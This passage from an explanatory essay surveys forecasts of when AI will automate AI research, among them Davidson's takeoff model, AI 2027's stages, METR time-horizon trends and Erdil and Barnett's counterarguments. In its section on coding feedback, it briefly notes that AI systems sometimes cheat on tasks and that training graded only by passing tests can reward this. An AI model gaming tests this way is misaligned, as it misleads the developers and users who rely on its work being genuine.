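The reviewer wanted Davidson to treat such figures as lower limits and to use the largest instead of averaging them. Comparisons between different kinds of work point to a larger gap. Researchers who extended the trend of OpenAI's language models projected that the easiest benchmarks would take 10,000 to 100,000 times less training to master than the hardest. Those benchmarks all tested language, and real jobs vary much more.

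Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that evidence from a single field understates the gap, and it gives more weight to comparisons between fields. He kept the figure at 10,000 because the difficulty of automating only part of a job suggests a smaller gap. He imagined an economy with 100 basic tasks in which every job needs 90 of them and a firm can use AI in a job only once the AI can do 80 of the 90. AI could learn dozens of basic tasks before any firm found a use for it. Then it would become useful in nearly every job at about the same time, and soon afterwards it could do all of them. In such an economy, AI that can readily do 20% of the work is only slightly less capable than AI that can do everything.

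This is a reasonable answer for much of the economy, where firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology. It is less convincing for AI research, because programmers began using coding assistants for part of their work almost as soon as the tools became available. If AI research is easier to automate in part, AI should start helping with it earlier, but the time between the first useful help and full automation should also be longer.

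If the hardest tasks stay as hard as Davidson thought, a wider gap between them and the easier tasks means that AI can do the easier ones sooner and spends longer helping researchers with the rest. In his model, full automation therefore comes earlier, even though the takeoff lasts longer. Shortening the takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

The reviewer also doubted that any model of this kind could be very accurate, and compared the attempt to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. Scott Alexander, who explained the model on his blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that every number in it was "at best an educated guess and at worst a wild guess". He noticed that the model's date for human-level AI matched what people in the field already expected, and he suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer looks sensible.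 He was less suspicious of its forecast of the takeoff's length, because there was no common opinion for it to match.

Alexander found that changing the inputs easily moved the date, but removing the acceleration was difficult. One way was to assume that 100 million AI researchers could hardly divide up the work. Another was to assume that they would spend nearly all their time waiting for people or machines to finish something. He thought that either assumption would have to be more extreme than what economists observe in ordinary industries, but those industries may be a poor guide because none has had 100 million workers who exist only as software.

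### Kokotajlo's run with lower requirements

The reviewer had suggested looking for the model's earliest surprising predictions so that people could check them. Davidson's own inputs produced few such predictions. Astral Codex Ten reported that in Davidson's main scenario, investors would not recognize AI's potential until about 2034. Alexander already thought in 2023 that this was far too late.

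Epoch AI had coded the model, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a public website where anyone could change the inputs and recalculate the forecast. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, used it to run the model with requirements he found more believable.

He lowered the computation needed to automate every cognitive task from 10^36 operations to 3 × 10^29, about three million times less. He reduced the gap from 10,000 to 100, since a lower total leaves less room for a large gap. He also set *r* back to 2.5, the value Davidson had drawn from image recognition data and then halved. With these inputs, AI in the model automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028.

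Two people who accepted the same model therefore disagreed by about fifteen years over when AI would be able to do everything, mostly because of one number that nobody can measure in advance. Davidson had also tried lower requirements, and with a median of about 10^31 operations, his simulations gave full automation by late 2033 and a takeoff of 1.7 years, measured across the economy.

Kokotajlo's figures were close to a story he had written about two years earlier, but he had chosen the main input to match the story's assumptions, so the similarity doesn't test the model. His figure for 2026 is a better test. It is not far from the 26% of research and development work that Anthropic said AI was completing with only high-level supervision in August 2026, though the model's figure covers tasks AI could readily do across the whole field, while Anthropic's covers work AI had done at one company.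 Even so, Kokotajlo's inputs have done better so far than Davidson's.

That is still weak evidence for what comes next in Kokotajlo's run. When AI does 32% of research tasks, the formula gives a speed-up of at least about 1.5 times, which people could easily mistake for the effect of larger budgets and more staff. The runaway progress in 2028 depends on AI taking over the remaining two-thirds of tasks within about two years, including the parts of research that take longest to check.

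## Forecasts that begin with coding agents

In 2023 Davidson had no good measure of how quickly AI was learning to do AI research, so he assumed that research would be automated ahead of other work. Over the next two years forecasters found a trend they thought was close to such a measure. Coding agents were completing longer and longer programming tasks, and an agent that can write and run any program can carry out most of the experiments that improve AI. The new forecasts therefore started with progress in programming and used it to predict when AI would automate research.

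### Why programming came first

Language models first learned to program from code that people had written. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this method and on artificially generated data.

Suppose a developer has a program with a known bug and tests that fail because of it. A coding agent reads the files, changes three lines and submits the result, and a computer runs the tests. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the steps the agent took more likely if the tests pass and less likely if they fail. If each attempt takes ten minutes and the developer runs a thousand at once, the model gets 144,000 graded attempts a day without anyone having to read them.

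A biologist whose cells take three weeks to grow can run many dishes at once, but she can try something, see the result and try something better only about seventeen times a year.

Much of AI research is similar to fixing a software bug. An experiment is usually a program that outputs a score, so a coding agent can run it, and a developer can reward the agent when the score improves.

However, the feedback is only as good as the test. Chan and colleagues cite work from March 2026 whose title states that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, would not be accepted by the software's maintainers. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks, and training that checks only whether the tests pass can reward cheating.

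### Automating only AI research

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. According to Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), he extrapolated the growth of effective compute five years ahead, to the level at which he judged that AI could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner argued that AI could automate AI research before any other work. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them and interpret the results, all on a computer. Machines could therefore take over the job without robot bodies and without waiting for other industries to reorganise. A company could then run vast numbers of automated researchers and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. The resulting AI would be much better and could solve robotics and speed up the rest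 of science and the economy.

This forecast adds a date to I. J. Good's argument, and the date is its weak part. Epoch AI objects that nobody can measure how much compute it takes to match the world's best AI researchers, so forecasters have to rely on intuition. Davidson and Kokotajlo had already reached dates fifteen years apart, largely because they made different guesses about a similar quantity.

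### The stages of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) replaced the single threshold with a series of stages, in a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. A supplement assigned each stage a multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would if people did all the research.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
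| Superhuman coder | Any programming task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work of AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best person | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, far better than the best person | 2,000 |

At the first stage, the company makes five weeks of progress on algorithms every week. The agents write all the code, but people still choose the experiments, and the experiments still take time to run. The company then uses the faster progress to build an AI that can choose the experiments too. Only the last of the four stages requires AI to be better than people at anything outside AI research, so this is a very strong version of the research-first view. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding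 to superintelligence during 2027.

Chan and colleagues' own calculation gives a slower acceleration, even though it assumes AI already does all the research and nothing else holds it back. They start from estimates that the software used to train AI doubles in efficiency about every four and a half months. Using average estimates of the returns to research effort, they find that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that growth can race towards infinity, as it does in some of these models, only if the time needed for each round of improvement also shrinks rapidly towards zero.

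*AI 2027* describes a scenario that Eli Lifland and his co-authors did not think was likely in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific possibility is also useful. He and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance, were somewhat later. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

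### Dating the first stage

The forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive relied partly on a measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts.

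Suppose a model completes nine in ten tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take two hours, and one in ten of those that take a day. Its 50% time horizon is two hours. This refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it keeps up to date, also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

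The horizon doubled about every seven months at first. According to Chan and colleagues, it has doubled about every three months since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

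*AI 2027* extended the trend to its estimate of the task length a superhuman coder would have to manage. If that length is a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow fiftyfold from today's 40 hours. That takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at the current rate, which gives a date in mid-2028. Requiring three years instead would delay that date by less than six months. If the horizon goes back to doubling every seven months, reaching one year takes more than three years. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether the recent pace continues than on the exact length required.

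Recent checks mostly support METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less reliable because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, an error that size would move a forecast by about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled human testers, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

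*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a problem with the early part of the trend. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Models could therefore progress from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks much more easily than from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, so the objection applies less to the recent trend, which starts from much longer tasks.

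It is much less clear that a long programming task resembles research. Epoch AI contrasts adapting a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear standard of success. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, had come to see "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to forecast when coding would be automated. The group doubted that anyone could say what horizon a fully automated coder needs, or even that any finite horizon would be enough.

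### How the authors changed their dates

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later after publication, then earlier again in 2026. For most of that time they were for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
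|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

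In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the things they could measure were advancing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that speed, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

That month the AI Futures Project added two methods that did not depend on time horizons. One extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. The other used coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is spring 2028.

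Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to each one, and the group conceded that its members might have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Even the present uplift is uncertain. An early METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's employees estimated 4 in a survey in April 2026.

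The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they meant, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. In the November update, the group also saw a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

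Their main reason was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

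The new date is less certain than the authors' agreement suggests. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on figures from Anthropic. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

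### The four reasons given in 2026

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published their paper in September 2026, two months before that revision. They gave four reasons why AI research may well be automated before most other work:

- It is mainly digital.
- It has many clear measures of success.
- Automating it would give a company a major competitive edge in the AI industry.
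- AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and unmatched expertise in them.

Davidson had made points similar to most of this list in 2023. In 2025, Stinebrickner-Kauffman's *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* gave nearly the same reasons for technical jobs, but cited the large amount of public code available for training rather than companies' own records. She and a colleague had interviewed more than 25 people in and around the technology industry and concluded that AI had not yet transformed most of their jobs.

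The paper adds evidence that some of these advantages matter in practice. In 2023 the case rested partly on the amount of public code that models could learn from. By 2026 developers had shown that models could also improve by making their own attempts and checking them, so they were no longer limited to learning from what people had already written. The argument about data has also changed, because public code is available to everyone but only an AI company has detailed records of how its researchers work, including their failed experiments.

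A competitive edge is a weaker reason to expect AI research to be automated early. It explains why companies will try, but drug companies also have strong motives to automate drug discovery, and they are still limited by how fast cells grow. The motive matters for AI companies because they can act on it directly by building the systems that do the work.

The list omits Davidson's expectation that AI research would attract little regulation. That expectation would fit badly with the paper's recommendations that governments require reports on the automation of AI research and consider limits on how quickly capabilities may increase. If governments followed this advice, AI research could face more legal obstacles than much ordinary office work.

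Chan and colleagues also tentatively extend METR's trend and estimate that AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This extrapolation assumes that a project of several months is mainly a longer version of a week-long task. That may be true of the coding, but over several months a researcher also has to decide repeatedly what to try next, and often cannot tell until much later whether she chose well.

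### Choosing which experiments to run

For the period after coding is automated, the forecasts depend most on research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas and experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how fast AI will progress in that period, mostly because they expect AI's research taste to improve at different rates, according to the AI Futures Project. One of the simpler extrapolations behind the November revision assumes that taste keeps improving at its recent rate and forecasts a superhuman AI researcher by the summer or autumn of 2027.

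Taste is hard to train the way developers train coding. A test suite can grade a bug fix in minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was good. Even then, nobody knows how well the rejected alternatives would have turned out. A company also tries far fewer research directions than bug fixes, so it has fewer results to learn from.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already good at part of this work. Chan and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which language models were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its models were sometimes better than people at judging which next steps were worth taking. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on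 tasks with checkable answers.

Models do much worse on open-ended work. In METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, a normal part of AI research. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. How much the evaluation designs count against the models depends partly on how often the same staff would find a colleague's first proposal useful.

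Part of the remaining difficulty is interpreting results. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. A researcher who cannot tell whether a bug or a bad idea caused a failure may abandon a good idea. This was one of the objections in Owen's interviews two years earlier, and better coding has only partly solved the problem.

These findings are compatible if research taste is several skills. One is predicting which of several proposed ideas will score higher, a question with a definite answer that a developer can learn by running the experiments. Another is designing an evaluation, which means deciding what is worth measuring, and only people who know the field can grade the result. AI seems to be near or above expert level at some forms of prediction, and well below it at designing evaluations.

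Chan and colleagues' point about company data could matter most here. A company that has run thousands of experiments could give a model the description of an old one, ask it to predict the result, and grade the answer immediately, because the company already knows the outcome. That would cut the wait for feedback from months to seconds, at least for ideas similar to ones the company has tried. The records are less likely to help with a new approach, because they don't show whether it would work.

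Epoch AI has tried to record progress on such work in more detail by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Its researchers split tasks that involve taste, such as deciding whether to run a promising training method at a larger scale, especially finely because people disagree about how well AI does them. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and suggest replacing them with tests inside AI companies. To test taste directly, a company could have AI systems and experienced researchers propose experiments separately, then run all the experiments with the same computing budget and compare how much each set improved the next model.

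## Erdil and Barnett's case that most other jobs come first

In March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* appeared, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in an essay for Epoch AI that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs, across many industries, before it could fully replace researchers. They rejected the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else." People who forecast from coding agents expect nearly the opposite order, with AI taking over AI research within a few years, while most other work has barely changed.

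Erdil and Barnett were disagreeing with the heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had presented faster research as the main way AI would benefit people. They accepted that AI able to do all research would be very valuable and might add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. They also agreed that researchers would be among the first to lose their jobs to today's models if research were mostly abstract reasoning, but they thought most research jobs required much more.

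### The tasks of a medical scientist

Erdil and Barnett took O*NET's 14 tasks for medical scientists and judged whether AI could do each one by abstract reasoning alone. They counted language, logic and mathematics as abstract reasoning, including writing reports, coding and proving theorems. They answered yes for six of the 14 tasks, but for only one of the five with the highest importance scores:

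| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |

The other five tasks they thought needed only reasoning were teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health officials and companies, and advising doctors.

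The result for the top five is less damaging than it seems, because weighting all 14 tasks by their importance scores puts the reasoning tasks at 40% of the job, close to the 43% from a simple count. Erdil and Barnett called their labels guesses, and some are debatable. Planning a study is mostly reasoning, even if directing one is not, and conferring with officials requires coordinating with other people, which they elsewhere describe as hard for AI.

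They then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, complex computer use, or physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical things or acting independently. To replace a researcher completely, AI would have to operate ordinary software through a screen, work with a team, keep a complicated project on course for months and run experiments in the physical world. Like the raters in the exposure studies, GPT-4.5 classified tasks from descriptions, without attempting them.

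### Why AI that can do research could do other jobs

AI with all of these abilities could do more than research. A claims handler at an insurance company, for example, uses several programs, writes letters and asks colleagues for missing information. A researcher does the same kinds of things over longer periods and with vaguer goals. If AI can do everything the researcher does, it can probably do the claims handler's job too, and could probably do it sooner because that job demands less.

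This inference assumes that jobs differ mainly in how much they demand of the same abilities, but they often require different ones. A pharmacist has to be right almost every time, while a researcher can be wrong most of the time and still make an important discovery. A shop assistant has to lift and carry things, which an AI researcher doesn't have to do.

The most direct reply to Erdil and Barnett is that AI research involves almost no laboratory work. People who train language models don't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples. Such tasks are good evidence that AI will be slow to automate biology, but they are no evidence about AI research. This reply greatly weakens the O*NET test.

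The need for independence over long projects remains, and it does apply to AI research. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) pointed out that real workplaces are messy and full of details that people overlook when they picture research as writing code and reasoning about results. He therefore did not expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Some people who expect research to be automated first agree with him about the difficulty, but base their view on AI companies' motives, data and expertise.

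Erdil and Barnett also compare different amounts of automation, predicting that AI will take over "a large share" of the workforce before it *fully* takes over research. Many people who expect AI research to be automated early could accept that. Davidson, whose model has AI research automated ahead of the economy, compared the share of research tasks AI could do with its share of the economy's tasks at the same date. AI could be ahead in research by that measure at every date and still be unable to do a few research tasks until after it had taken over a large share of the workforce.

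Models have improved quickly at ordinary remote work since the essay appeared. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The rise favours Erdil's view that research and other computer work are about equally hard, because we might have expected ordinary projects to lag much further behind if the two abilities were largely separate. But a freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a finished product, which makes it easier to automate than most jobs.

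### What the work is worth

Erdil and Barnett argue that companies should earn more from AI that does ordinary work than from AI that does research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that private research contributed 0.2 percentage points of this and public research about as much again, which together make up roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machinery and equipment. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on labour in research.

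This argument is about value and incentives, and it gives no reason to think that research is harder to automate. It affects the order only to the extent that companies must choose which kind of work to develop AI for. They do have to make some choices because training data and chips are limited, but they can use the same general-purpose model for research and other jobs.

The 20% figure also covers all American research, and the incentives in AI research are different. Erdil and Barnett point out that a company usually captures little of the value of its own discoveries, since other firms benefit from them too. But an AI company that speeds up its own research gets a better version of the product it sells, and it can keep its methods secret for a while. The blog post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that AI companies are always under pressure to speed up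 their own researchers, so they use each improvement as soon as it is available and automation advances steadily. Less profitable kinds of work get little attention until AI research is automated, and AI companies could then automate them quickly. If that is right, AI research would be automated first, but perhaps not long before other work.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI research could accelerate for long by itself, because researchers need both ideas and the computing power to run experiments. If ideas can replace experiments only as easily as machines replace workers in American manufacturing, software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before a shortage of chips stopped the acceleration.

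Forethought, a research organisation, replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that thinking can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. It sees a good chance that a shortage of chips would not slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages. Nobody has settled the question by measurement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research.

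### Erdil's twenty years

The shortage of computing power is the main reason Erdil's dates are so late. In April 2025, his median estimate was that AI able to do all remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave a 30% chance that it would arrive within ten.

Erdil reached the 20 years by comparing the computing power of chips and brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would by then buy data centres that perform about 10^26 operations a second. He puts a human brain at 10^15, so all the brains in the world perform about 10^25, a tenth as much. He expects the first AI workers to use computing power no more efficiently than people do, so AI could not do most of the world's remote work until there were enough chips to match the brains of the people now doing it.

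Erdil also projected the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. If that revenue kept growing at its recent average rate, in seven or eight years it would match the roughly $20 trillion a year that people worldwide earn for work they could do remotely. He thought growth would slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation.

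Both calculations are about replacing an entire workforce. AI research employs very few people, so a company would need only a tiny part of the world's chips to replace its own researchers. Erdil's estimate of the computing power AI workers need is therefore a much better argument against automating all remote work early than against automating AI research early. For AI research, he has to rely on the limit on experiments and the difficulty of the job, arguments he admitted were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

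### Pay, brilliance and partial help

Critics have also replied that the first AI able to do a whole job will be expensive to run, so employers will use it first to replace highly paid people. If it costs $200 an hour, nobody would use it in place of an accountant who costs $60 an hour, but an AI company would use it in place of a researcher who costs $500.

Erdil's own account of costs supports this reply, but only as a claim about deployment. He thinks AI has a smaller advantage in speed and cost at the tasks it learns later. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he writes, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at work such as online research. If AI is expensive when it first becomes able to do remote jobs, pay will partly determine which jobs it takes first. This would matter little if running costs fell quickly.

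Another reply is that research rewards exceptional ability more than most jobs do. A brilliant researcher may be worth far more than an average one, and one excellent idea can make up for many useless ones. So a system that is sometimes brilliant but often wrong could be useful in research long before anyone trusted it in surgery. Narayanan and his colleagues have measured how far reliability lags behind ability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a talk at the ICML conference, he reported that leading models' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five to ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving the same result twice, coping with small changes in the task and noticing mistakes.

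That gap holds AI back more in a bank or a hospital than in an experiment, where failure does little harm. But a good idea is only useful if someone can recognise it. If a system has a hundred ideas and one is excellent, finding it may take a hundred experiments, each of which uses computing power. The reply therefore holds for changes that take little computing power to test, such as making a program run faster, but is weak for new designs that researchers have to test at full scale, where the limit on computing power is most severe.

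The last objection is that AI can speed up research without replacing researchers. Erdil and Barnett answered in advance that programmers have been automating parts of research with software libraries for decades, and laboratories have done the same with equipment, yet science has not accelerated dramatically. That was a fair answer for AI research too in March 2025, but it is weaker now, given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic.

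Faster progress does not have to keep getting faster, however. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI must help researchers for the acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips. They measured AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation has three parts:

(gain in algorithms from research) × (gain in research from AI's ability) × (gain in AI's ability from algorithms) > 1

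They took the first part to be 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. They took the last part to be 6.5, which means that a 15% gain in the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about one point. So the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive, which is enough to produce the next point. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so each point produces only a little over half of the next.

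The calculation is sensitive to the first part. If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort measure the same thing, the highest would lower the threshold to about 8%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their inputs are uncertain, and they think the 9% has been rising. So partial automation matters, as the critics said, and it has already made the comparison with full automation of research less important. But this does not show that AI research is about to pull far ahead of the rest of the economy.

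Cunningham and colleagues also describe how research could accelerate without AI becoming able to do most other jobs. They separate narrow ability, which improves algorithms, from broad ability, which raises economic output. If developers can train AI to optimise algorithms but lack the data to train it for other work, narrow ability can speed up its own growth while broad ability grows slowly. Erdil and Barnett's inference from automating research to automating everything else would then fail, because the research that AI had taken over would not need the full range of a researcher's skills. This is a possibility in a model, and they do not claim to have observed it. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow gains could eventually spill over into work that is harder to check.

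### One of the first and one of the last

In May 2025, Erdil and Barnett, with Tamay Besiroglu, applied their argument to programming. They expected that AI might start automating software engineering earlier than most other office work but finish later. Once AI wrote nearly all the code, they thought, engineers would spend more of their time deciding what a program should do, planning features, testing, and coordinating with other teams. In their view, a company could do without engineers only if AI could do nearly everything a person does at a computer, which would probably happen after AI had taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs.

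Erdil and colleagues blamed the limits of training. The simulated workplaces used to train coding agents in 2025 were crude. Most could not involve more than two people or agents working together, and the connection to the messaging program Slack did not allow searches. They compared training in these simulations to learning software engineering without the internet. They proposed starting with records of professionals at work and then letting models practise in much richer simulations.

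Their company, Mechanize, sells such simulations to the leading AI laboratories and hopes eventually to help automate all valuable work. Erdil and Barnett had written in March that AI companies would earn more from automating ordinary office tasks than from building models as clever as Nobel laureates, and Mechanize gains if those companies agree. Still, the founders' timelines are longer than that commercial interest might suggest. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate*, Barnett thought it could take 10 to 20 years for agents to handle any job done on a computer, and Besiroglu and Erdil thought 20 to 30.

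Their account of software engineering fits what has happened since. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take people years or even decades, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it would manage only tasks that take hours or days. The forecast still put the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Someone can therefore expect AI to do enormous programming projects very soon and still doubt that it will replace the people who decide which projects are worth doing.

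### Why software engineers still have jobs

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor looked at what has happened to software engineers. Software is a good test because AI is very capable at it, companies have adopted AI quickly, and few regulations stand in the way.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing and taking responsibility for it. AI has made building much faster. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which agents increased the lines of code written about eightfold but software releases by only 30%. Narayanan has guessed that building was about a third of the work. If so, doing it instantly would raise output by at most 50%, and a 30% gain is plausible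 even if AI does nearly all the coding.

They also checked well-known layoffs that people had blamed on AI and found other causes. Snap, for example, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026 after an investor demanded savings. More than 160 companies filed notices of mass layoffs in New York in the first year after the state began asking whether AI was involved, and none said that it was. These forms are weak evidence, because companies fill them in and may not want to admit that AI played a part. Layoffs are also the wrong thing to measure, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, because employers who need fewer people usually start by hiring fewer.

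Their best evidence comes from economists at the Federal Reserve. AI has slowed hiring of software engineers without replacing them. Employment was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than the economists estimated it would have without AI. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9% fewer jobs. The study missed people who had started working for themselves, so the true loss may be smaller.

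Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that better AI will not remove the need for people to decide and deliver. They argue that people will move on to harder decisions as AI takes over easier ones, and that society can choose to keep people accountable through law. Part of this is a forecast and part is a policy they favour, and two or three years of hiring data cannot establish either. Willison (2026), a software developer who discussed their essay in a blog post, found that AI was already helping him decide what to build and check the result. He thought his value came from understanding the problems and their solutions deeply. If his experience is common, AI is starting to do parts of the job that Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep doing.

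Their explanation also applies less well to AI research than to ordinary software. A bank that releases faulty code can lose its customers' money, so somebody has to understand the code and answer for it. Most experiments at an AI company never reach a customer, and a failed one usually wastes only time and computing power. People there still have to decide what to try and interpret the results, but less of their work is delivering something that outsiders rely on. AI could therefore do a larger share of AI research than of other software work, even if it were no better at research than at other programming.

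## What AI companies measured of their own research in 2026

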